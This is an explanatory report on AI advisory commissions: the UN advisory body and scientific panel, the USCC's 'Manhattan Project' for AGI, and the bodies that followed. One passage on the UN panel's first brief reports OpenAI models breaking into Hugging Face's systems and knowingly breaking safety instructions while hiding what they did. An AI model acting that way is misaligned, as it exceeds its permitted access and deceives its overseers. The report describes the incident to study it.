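Clifford took about six months to produce the plan, and the Californian group took less than nine. Each reported while the leader who had asked for the advice still wanted it. Both easily passed Tama's two-year test for adoption, even though neither followed a disaster. Their recommendations were very different, largely because the governments that appointed them had different aims. Newsom had asked for guardrails, and the Californian group proposed disclosure and reporting measures, while Clifford proposed computing power and data centres to meet Starmer's goal of growth.

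The members' own views explain less. Clifford had helped Rishi Sunak's government organise the world's first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a plan he wrote for a summit on catastrophic risk would have looked quite different from the one he wrote for Starmer. Li had opposed SB 1047, California's first safety bill, and then co-led the report that helped the second one pass. But leaders choose advisers they expect to be useful, so their aims and their choice of adviser are not fully separate causes. California's legislature had also shown with SB 1047 that it would keep pressing for a law, whatever the panel recommended.

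Both governments were also slowest to act on the advice that least suited their aims. Newsom wanted rules that the AI industry could accept, and outside evaluation, the one main proposal that SB 53 reduced to a disclosure requirement, was probably the panel's most intrusive. In Britain, ministers were slowest on regulation, where they had met half of Clifford's recommendations by the time they had met three-quarters of those in the whole plan.

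## How a UN advisory body led to a scientific panel

Unlike Gavin Newsom and Keir Starmer, who could put much of their advisers' work into effect themselves, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has to persuade member states, which create and pay for new UN institutions. In October 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence for a year to recommend how the world should govern AI. The UN chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. The body made seven recommendations, and member states have carried out two of them roughly as proposed.

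### Seven recommendations and no agency

The main complaint of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was that most countries had no say in governing AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examines seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. Developing countries also hosted none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. Experts who frame the problem as exclusion will tend to propose ways to include more countries. Most of the report's seven recommendations were for either institutions open to every country or help for countries that could not afford computing power.

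The members considered an international AI agency but did not propose one. They had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared extinction, and they could not say which outcome was more likely. They also worried about the difficulty of building large international institutions. But they said monitoring, verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew more acute.

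The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it. A single objector therefore had less power than in the AI HLEG, which tried to find a text that all 52 members would sign.

### From the report to the resolution

The advisory body published its final report on 19 September 2024. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The final report is very unlikely to have influenced that decision, because drafts of the Compact from that spring already contained both ideas. The advisory body's interim report of December 2023 is a more likely influence. But the same UN office supported the advisory body and the negotiations on the Compact, so here too it is hard to tell where the ideas came from.

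Member states then negotiated the details for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

| Recommendation | Fate |
|---|---|
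| Scientific panel | Adopted: created in August 2025, with 40 members |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Adopted in part: up to two days, once a year |
| Exchange for AI standards | Adopted in part: international standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
| Network of centres to develop countries' AI skills and capacity | Not adopted in the resolution, which relies on existing UN programmes |
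| Global fund for AI | Not adopted in the resolution; Guterres was still seeking $3 billion in February 2026 |
| Global framework for AI training data | Replaced by a UN working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Adopted in part: an office for all digital and emerging technologies opened in January 2025 |

Member states were more willing to set up meetings and reports than to provide money. Congress similarly accepted the small organisational changes the NSCAI proposed more readily than its proposed $32 billion research budget. The gap the fund was meant to fill remains. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips.

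### What the panel may not do

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. It can report that a safeguard often fails, but it cannot tell governments to require a better one.

Negotiators did not exactly take this power away, because the advisory body had also wanted a panel that would survey evidence. But it had also wanted special reports on "significant gaps in the governance landscape", which would have come close to telling governments what to do. The resolution does not mention such reports. It also omits the advisory body's proposal that countries use the dialogue to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

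The ban on military subjects became stricter with each draft. In June 2025, the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. The third draft, dated 24 June, said that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. By the fourth draft, on 17 July, the limit also applied to everything the panel and the dialogue would do, and the General Assembly kept that wording. The advisory body had suggested that a UN AI office focus on civilian uses, so the exclusion was not a complete reversal. But it prevents the panel from assessing targeting systems or autonomous weapons, even though the same AI model can often serve both civilians and soldiers.

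The resolution also requires the UN Secretariat to support the panel and the dialogue from existing resources, and other help depends on voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

The panel's independence rules are stricter than those for most of the other AI panels. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Governments can give the panel's co-chairs their views up to twice a year, but the resolution does not let them approve the text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line.

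### The first reports and the Geneva dialogue

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to Reuters' account in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, an annual report is out of date well before the next one appears. The *Preliminary Report* also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules, but once the evidence is clear, it may be too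 late to act.

The thematic briefs partly solve this problem. On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July. In it, Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue that goal and worked in an environment that let it do so. All three conditions were present in this case.

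The panel drew two lessons. The simpler was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Although the panel is non-prescriptive, one member, Qinghua Lu, came close to a recommendation in saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

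The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Two months later came the main result, an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It described broad support for protecting children and for helping developing countries build and govern AI as well as use it.

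The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the dialogue its legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder. Almost nobody opposes protecting children, so support for that is weak evidence that countries could agree on limits for frontier AI. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments and seeking "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI.

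### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition. The UN, the EU, the OECD and thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated people to an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text.

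The safety report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work. Like the UN panel, it makes no policy recommendations. Its subject is narrower, because the UN panel also covers AI's benefits, its economic effects and its influence on culture and democracy. The UN panel can also claim to speak to all 193 member states, while the safety report began with a summit of fewer than 30 governments. The two still overlap considerably on risk. Because the same person heads both, they are less likely to contradict each other, but governments also get fewer independent opinions than there are reports.

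### Why experts might decline to recommend

Governments that disagree about policy can still pay for the same evidence. American and Chinese officials could both support a report on whether safety tests work, but probably not one that recommended they share the results. Machine learning researchers also have no special expertise in choosing between a liability law and a licensing system, since that choice depends on costs, values and a country's courts. And a panel whose mandate is due for review has good reason not to tell its sponsors what to do.

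Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but that governments need assessments that take account of political realities. He thinks institutions that fail to balance these needs lose their authority.

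A report without recommendations is still not neutral, because it has to define the problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI, which resembles those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act but includes less about the people who design and develop the systems. Salvaggio thinks governments that borrow the definition may overlook those people's responsibility. This criticism of the definition is fair, but Salvaggio also quotes a passage from the same report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

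Evidence can also be as divisive as policy. The AI HLEG's members fought over whether AGI was a realistic danger, which is a question about facts. Findings are also easier to ignore than recommendations. Congress could make the Pentagon explain why it had rejected the NSCAI's proposals, but there are no proposals to reject when a report contains only findings. Tama's test for adoption cannot be applied to such a report.

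The UN panel probably could not have been created with a mandate to prescribe policy, since at least one government would likely have demanded a General Assembly vote on giving 40 experts that role. Others therefore have to turn the panel's findings into proposals.

### The call for a framework within a year

At the Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The advisory body had included sharing information about incidents in its proposed dialogue, but the 2025 resolution left that part out.

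The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the panel and the dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This goes well beyond the advisory body's seven recommendations, towards the stronger functions that the body had put off until the risks became more acute. Guterres also warned about AI in targeting and in the control of nuclear weapons, two subjects that neither the panel nor the dialogue may discuss.

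In September, 128 delegations spoke about AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five delegations four years earlier (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026)). But countries disagree on what the UN should do. On 25 November, a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*). The EU and Canada objected largely to the procedure, so the 57 votes were not all against UN involvement. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second dialogue, a direct result of setting up the process without a budget.

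The United States has a more basic objection, which is to global AI governance itself. In 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, then spoke against such governance at the Security Council. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the Security Council statement as a sharper break with earlier US positions, including those of Trump's first term. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, again rejected a global framework and urged governments to consider AI's opportunities before restrictions. In September, technology executives convened by Trump signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

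The United States cannot veto a General Assembly resolution, but it does not have to follow one. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A framework without the United States would therefore leave out many of the companies it most needs to cover. Guterres will not negotiate the framework, because his term ends on 31 December 2026.

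## The call for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI

In November 2024, the USCC urged Congress to make sure the United States built AGI before China. The first of its 32 recommendations that year was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

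The commissioners heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings, on subjects from consumer goods to the Middle East, and all 12 approved the report, according to the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They put the AGI programme first among the ten recommendations they considered most important.

### Contracts and a priority rating

The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) proposes two measures for the programme. Under the first, Congress would give the executive branch money and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Yearly spending bills usually fund federal contracts, so a company that builds a data centre for the government risks losing its funding before it finishes. A multiyear contract reduces that risk.

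The defense secretary would also give a "DX Rating" to the goods that AI developers need. This is the higher of two ratings that the government uses to give its orders priority. If an American supplier had promised the same chips to a commercial customer and to a DX project, it would have to supply the project first. But the government cannot normally impose these ratings on foreign manufacturers, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. The rating could therefore redirect chips more easily than it could increase their supply.

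The recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) includes no budget, deadline or lead agency, and neither of its two measures deals with safety. It also does not specify who would own the AGI. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the main plants even where companies operated them. The USCC, by contrast, wanted to pay companies that already owned their models.

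Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, as in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. He also said he would rather the US government had AGI than China's. The commission had largely left the details to the executive branch, but they matter because the government would not necessarily control an AGI that it had paid a company to build.

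### The argument for being first

At the hearing where the commissioners presented their report, Kuiken said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2024). Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, and later became an under secretary of state.

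The argument assumes that the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, and that China might be that country. The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a lasting lead, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States did. A lead in AGI might last longer if AGI could quickly improve itself, or end sooner if a rival stole the model. The recommendation does not discuss either possibility.

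On the second claim, Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), gives plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead the world in AI. The Chinese government had set that goal for 2030, and state-led investment in its chip industry had passed $150 billion. But the chapter also describes China's success in AI as "mixed" and puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It cites industry insiders who thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, while Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more.

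None of this amounts to a Chinese AGI programme. The chapter mentions Project 596, the national effort that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, but identifies no equivalent for AGI. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony published by CSET from the hearing the chapter drew on, focused on investment and the commercial development of AI.

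### Lovely's criticism

On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked why the commissioners had included no solid evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Lovely did not claim to know that it wasn't. In almost 800 pages, Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

Lovely also pointed out that China's 2017 AI plan aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $140 billion at the exchange rate the USCC used. That looks more like ordinary industrial policy than a plan to transform the world economy. Lovely thought the closest parallel was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have far fewer.

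Some of the criticism concerned mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and wrote that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". Their definition of AGI was also inconsistent. It required systems to be "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains but also to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it was unclear whether a system that only matched human experts would meet the programme's goal.

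The mistakes suggest that nobody with technical expertise checked the text carefully, but errors such as misnaming a chatbot don't show that the panel was wrong about strategy. The 2017 plan is also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted seven years later. Lovely's main point is much stronger, because the commissioners had a professional staff, expert witnesses and intelligence briefings, and still published nothing to support the claim that China was racing to AGI. They could have put secret evidence in a classified annex, but Kuiken's later explanation did not rely on any.

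### Expecting to be surprised

Kuiken told Axios that he had advised the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. By then, the Chinese company DeepSeek had provided a good example. In January 2025 it had released R1, a model close to the best American ones, although US export controls limited China's access to advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder had also said openly that the company's goal was AGI.

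DeepSeek's success shows that the estimates in the USCC's chapter were too complacent about Chinese AI. But one company's ambition does not establish that China has a state programme, and a general expectation that China will surprise the United States could justify a crash programme for almost any technology. That expectation is a better reason to improve intelligence on Chinese AI, which would cost less and would be useful whether or not China was racing. An American programme might also prompt China to start the race that the commissioners feared.

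The commissioners wanted to act early against a possible threat from China, but were willing to deal with one from AGI later. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks and said people would have to confront them "along the way". Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was not worried by the Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI. He was more concerned that the United States might be complacent while China surged ahead.

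The commission's own staff have since described China's strategy differently. Ngor Luong, who testified to the USCC for the 2024 report and later joined its staff, explains in *Two Loops* (2026) that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI, with less emphasis than the English term on rivalling human minds. China aims to spread such systems through factories, public services and research, and expects leadership to come from wide use rather than "a single breakthrough model".

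The spending figures fit this account. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025. One estimate for China's main cloud providers was below $40 billion, and another for the whole country was $98 billion. The American model with the most training computation that year, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much as the top Chinese model. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its strategy or adopted it because it lacks chips. If the shortage is the reason, China could pursue AGI more directly once it had enough chips.

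### What Congress did

Congress does not appear to have created the programme by early December 2026. The nearest measure in the 2026 NDAA is the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI, which is meant to study AGI rather than build it. Congress also gave the Energy Department $150 million in a July 2025 budget law to prepare scientific data for AI and start work on self-improving models for science. That work is closer to the commission's idea, but the funding is far too small for a race to AGI when companies were spending hundreds of billions.

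This outcome is fairly normal for the USCC. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the commission's proposals as "often not acted upon". That is an impression rather than a count, and no one seems to publish an adoption rate for the USCC like the one the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's successors calculate.

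The second of the USCC's ten recommendations in 2024 was to end the "de minimis" exemption, which let online shoppers import goods worth less than $800 without paying duty. Trump ended it for goods from China in May 2025, and in July Congress voted to repeal it for all countries from 2027. The commission deserves only limited credit, because the Biden administration had proposed restrictions two months before the report. Still, the repeal suggests that the AGI proposal did not fail simply because Congress ignores the USCC. Repealing the exemption was a specific change to an existing law and had years of political support, whereas the AGI programme would have needed a budget, an agency and a decision about who would own the result.

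### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the recommendation, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data on one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission differs considerably in its details from the commission's proposal.

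| | USCC proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China does | Speed up research in fields such as energy, biotechnology and materials |
| Legal basis | New law | Executive order |
| Role of companies | Multi-year contracts to pursue AGI | Partnerships with the department and its laboratories |
| Priority for supplies | DX rating | None in the order |
| Money | New funding from Congress, with no amount given | No new money in the order itself |

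There is no good evidence that the Genesis Mission came from the USCC. The commission may have made the Manhattan Project comparison more familiar, but the order creating the mission does not mention AGI or adopt either of the measures the commission recommended. The Energy Department also had its own reason to mention the Manhattan Project, because it inherited several laboratories from it, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025.

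### The proposal in later reports

The USCC does not seem to have publicly repeated its recommendation in later years. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes proposals on biotechnology, advanced chips and manufacturing, and a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the quantum proposal, as newspapers had led with AGI the year before.

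The commissioners were more open about their evidence this time. They wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, they were presuming that China was racing to build quantum computers that could break encryption and was probably hiding its most advanced work. The AGI recommendation had not made clear which of its claims were assumptions.

One of the 2025 recommendations, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified. Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that this recommendation covers AI, although the public text doesn't mention it. The commissioners may have renewed the AGI proposal in secret, but there is no public evidence that they did.

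By 2026 Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI programme to Axios, were the commission's chair and vice chair. That summer they led its first visit to China in seven years. In August Kuiken called for a national data strategy, which he described as the commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters interview relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The commission was concerned that China was systematically collecting data from factories and other workplaces that American companies could not gather from the internet.

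The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes several of its 30 recommendations. The commissioners want independent security reviews before critical infrastructure and other sensitive users adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also want companies that export advanced AI chips to China to prove that the sales will not reduce the supply available to Americans. The recommendations described by Radio Free Asia do not include an AGI programme. These newer proposals fit Luong's account of a contest over data and widespread use better than they fit a race to a single invention.

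### A phrase already in circulation

A commission can also influence policy by changing what people discuss, even if nobody enacts its proposal. The AGI recommendation attracted far more attention than most of the USCC's work, and officials later used similar language, including in Wright's remarks and the Genesis order. *A Month of Executive Orders and Congressional Disorder* (The Capitol Hill Reader, 2026) also lists a presidential action from that autumn called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

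The "Manhattan Project" language predated the commission's recommendation. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay predicting that the US government would take over the effort to build AGI. By July, allies of Trump were drafting an executive order to start several "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. The commission may have picked up the idea from this debate. Its proposal of a DX rating was more distinctive. If the rating were included in a later bill or order, that would be better evidence of the commission's influence, but so far that does not appear to have happened.

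In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in a paper with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They warned that China would not simply accept such a project and might sabotage it. The paper is better evidence than the Genesis Mission that the call affected the debate, because they rejected the specific idea of a state programme to reach AGI first, although Aschenbrenner had also helped to spread that idea. Schmidt's commission had asked Congress for billions of dollars to stay ahead of China, so his opposition shows that even a strong supporter of competing with China could think the proposal too dangerous.

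## What outlasts a commission and what is shut down

Tama found that lobbying after publication helps a panel succeed, but a temporary panel usually loses its staff and money just when that work begins. Some members of the AI and cybersecurity panels founded successor organisations, and others took government jobs or publicly tracked how much of their advice the government had followed. When Schmidt argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in March 2025, the NSCAI had been closed for more than three years, and he was chairing a private organisation he had founded to continue its work. Other panels had little chance to follow up, because governments dismissed their members or dropped their proposals.

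### The Special Competitive Studies Project

Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on 5 October 2021, the month the NSCAI closed. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists Robert Work, the NSCAI's vice chairman, as a board member. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive, and Tara Rigler, its spokesperson, also moved to SCSP. Mac Thornberry, who had nominated Schmidt to the commission, joined the board of advisers.

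*As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) reported that Schmidt was committing his own money to SCSP. In a press release that October, SCSP (2021) described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another one, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. It therefore does not need a vote in Congress to stay open, but legislators have no say in what it studies or who runs it. The NSCAI, as a government body, could send Congress draft legislation, whereas US tax law heavily penalises private foundations for lobbying for particular bills. Foundations may still publish non-partisan analysis and advise a committee that asks in writing.

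Bajraktari says he and Schmidt founded SCSP at the urging of Henry Kissinger, who had led a similar project for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s. SCSP says that project shaped President Dwight Eisenhower's policies and both parties' 1960 presidential campaigns, and that SCSP has the same potential. SCSP's stated aim is for the United States to win a "techno-economic competition" by 2030, which applies the NSCAI's race framing to more technologies.

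By October 2026, SCSP had published reports on fusion supply chains, Chinese electric cars, AI in espionage and AI's effects on army jobs, and had worked with Gallup to poll Americans about AI. It also ran two commissions, one on quantum technology and one called the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing. The robotics commission had just released ten preliminary findings. Despite its official-sounding name, it would not meet Tama's definition, because SCSP set it up without Congress or the executive branch.

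SCSP's overview of its work lists no laws or policies that it claims to have brought about. The best evidence of its influence concerns the $32 billion a year for AI research that the NSCAI had proposed. Bajraktari was still requesting that sum at a Senate forum in 2023. In May 2024 the four senators who had organised the forum, led by Chuck Schumer, endorsed the figure in a plan for AI policy and credited the NSCAI. They could have taken it from the commission's final report, but Bajraktari had reminded them of it.

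SCSP's influence on how people in Washington think is harder to establish. Its May 2024 report, *Vision for Competitiveness*, came out a month before Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on AGI. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that mainstream discussion of technology and security was already moving toward views similar to the essay's. If so, SCSP may have reflected existing opinion as much as it changed it.

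### Commissioners who took government jobs

Jason Matheny, one of the four NSCAI commissioners behind its paper on ethics, joined the Biden White House as a senior adviser on technology and national security in March 2021, the month the final report came out. The report had called for export controls on chipmaking equipment, and his new job put him in a position to work on them. He left in July 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government. The administration imposed its controls that October.

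Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, under Matheny, had also helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The NSCAI had recommended few such requirements for private companies, so this work went beyond the commission's report. Matheny's later work may reflect his own views more than those he had agreed on with the 14 other commissioners.

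The Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed a national cyber director to coordinate the government's work on cybersecurity. Congress created the post in the 2021 NDAA, and in June 2021 the Senate confirmed Chris Inglis, a member of the commission, as the first director. His appointment let one of the commissioners decide how the new office would work in practice.

Jacob Helberg, who had defended the USCC's call for an AGI programme, became under secretary of state for economic affairs in October 2025. The State Department has no power to fund such a programme or to give AI companies priority for supplies. Helberg instead launched Pax Silica, an agreement with Japan, South Korea and other partners to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips.

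Two other NSCAI commissioners moved to advisory posts. Eric Horvitz joined Biden's council of science advisers in 2021, and Gilman Louie joined the president's board of intelligence advisers in 2022. The posts gave them a new audience for the commission's ideas, but they still had no power to put those ideas into effect.

These careers show that governments thought highly of people who had served on the panels, but not that serving gave those people their influence. Matheny had already run the intelligence community's research agency, and Inglis had been deputy director of the National Security Agency. Their reputations probably earned them their seats on the commissions as well as their later jobs. These examples also leave out commissioners who never joined the government, such as Andy Jassy, who became chief executive of Amazon in 2021.

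### The Solarium Commission's yearly count

The fullest record of what happened to a panel's advice comes from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The 2021 NDAA added to the commission's mandate an annual review of how far the government had carried out its recommendations. According to CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, the commission closed as a government body late that year but continued as a non-profit project with a smaller staff, funded mainly by a think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

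The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) sorts the original 82 recommendations into five groups. A recommendation counts as implemented if Congress has passed it, the president has ordered it or the government has taken some other definitive action. "Nearing implementation" covers partial measures and bills with a clear path to approval. Recommendations "on track" are under consideration or show other signs of progress. The table converts the report's percentages into numbers of recommendations.

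| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Nearing implementation | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| On track | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Limited progress | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Significant barriers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The number of recommendations implemented rose every year until 2024 and then fell by ten. Ma and Montgomery blame budget and staff cuts, turnover and unstable leadership at important agencies. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the government's main cybersecurity agency by nearly 17 per cent and its workforce by about a third. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of a centre for analysing cyber threats, which had given infrastructure companies monthly classified briefings.

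The national cyber director's office survived, and the Senate confirmed its third director that same month. Congress created the office by law, so a president cannot abolish it. An administration can more easily close a centre that its predecessor revived. But a law does not guarantee an office enough staff to do its job. The cybersecurity agency also exists by law, and it still lost much of its capacity.

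The drop is a serious problem for Tama's two-year test. Many of the Solarium Commission's proposals passed the test in 2021, and nothing that happened in 2025 could change that result. A five-year count shows that some of those successes were temporary.

The scores still depend on the judgement of people who support the recommendations, and they contain at least one mistake. Ma and Montgomery write that the government has implemented or nearly implemented more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including later ones, but their chart gives 79, or 68 per cent. Even so, a count that can go down is more believable than a list of successes. The scoring also keeps unpopular proposals available, since the "significant barriers" category includes ideas that are ready to be taken up if a future crisis prompts action, as happened with the Hart-Rudman Commission's plan.

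No AI panel appears to publish a comparable count. Congress required the Pentagon to report on the NSCAI's recommendations for two years, but that covered only one department. The closest a panel has come is a summary by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC, 2024), which was created to advise the president. It lists eight kinds of recommendation that Biden's executive order put into practice, including chief AI officers in federal agencies, a White House AI council and a national research computing resource.

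The summary does not give the share of the committee's advice that these represent, but the committee's first annual report alone proposed 24 actions. The NSCAI had also recommended the computing resource before the committee first met, so both panels could claim credit for it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his budget office kept the chief AI officers, so some of the advice remained in effect.

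### The Homeland Security board

On the same day, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including those on the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The Biden administration had set up the board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as civil rights leaders.

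The board's main product was a framework that the department published in November 2024, which divided responsibility for safety among the organisations involved:

- AI developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities.
- Cloud companies should vet their suppliers and watch for suspicious activity.
- Infrastructure operators should monitor how AI systems perform and be open about using them.

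All of this was voluntary. Companies can still follow the framework, but the board no longer exists to promote or update it.

The dismissal letter, which Reuters saw, gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as the reason. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the decision "brash and shortsighted" because no qualified replacements were ready, and asked the department to reinstate the members or appoint new ones quickly. Instead, on 12 March, DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) formally ended the board and several other committees, including a council that had given companies legal protection when they shared threat information with the government. Ma and Montgomery want the council restored because infrastructure operators have become more cautious about talking to officials.

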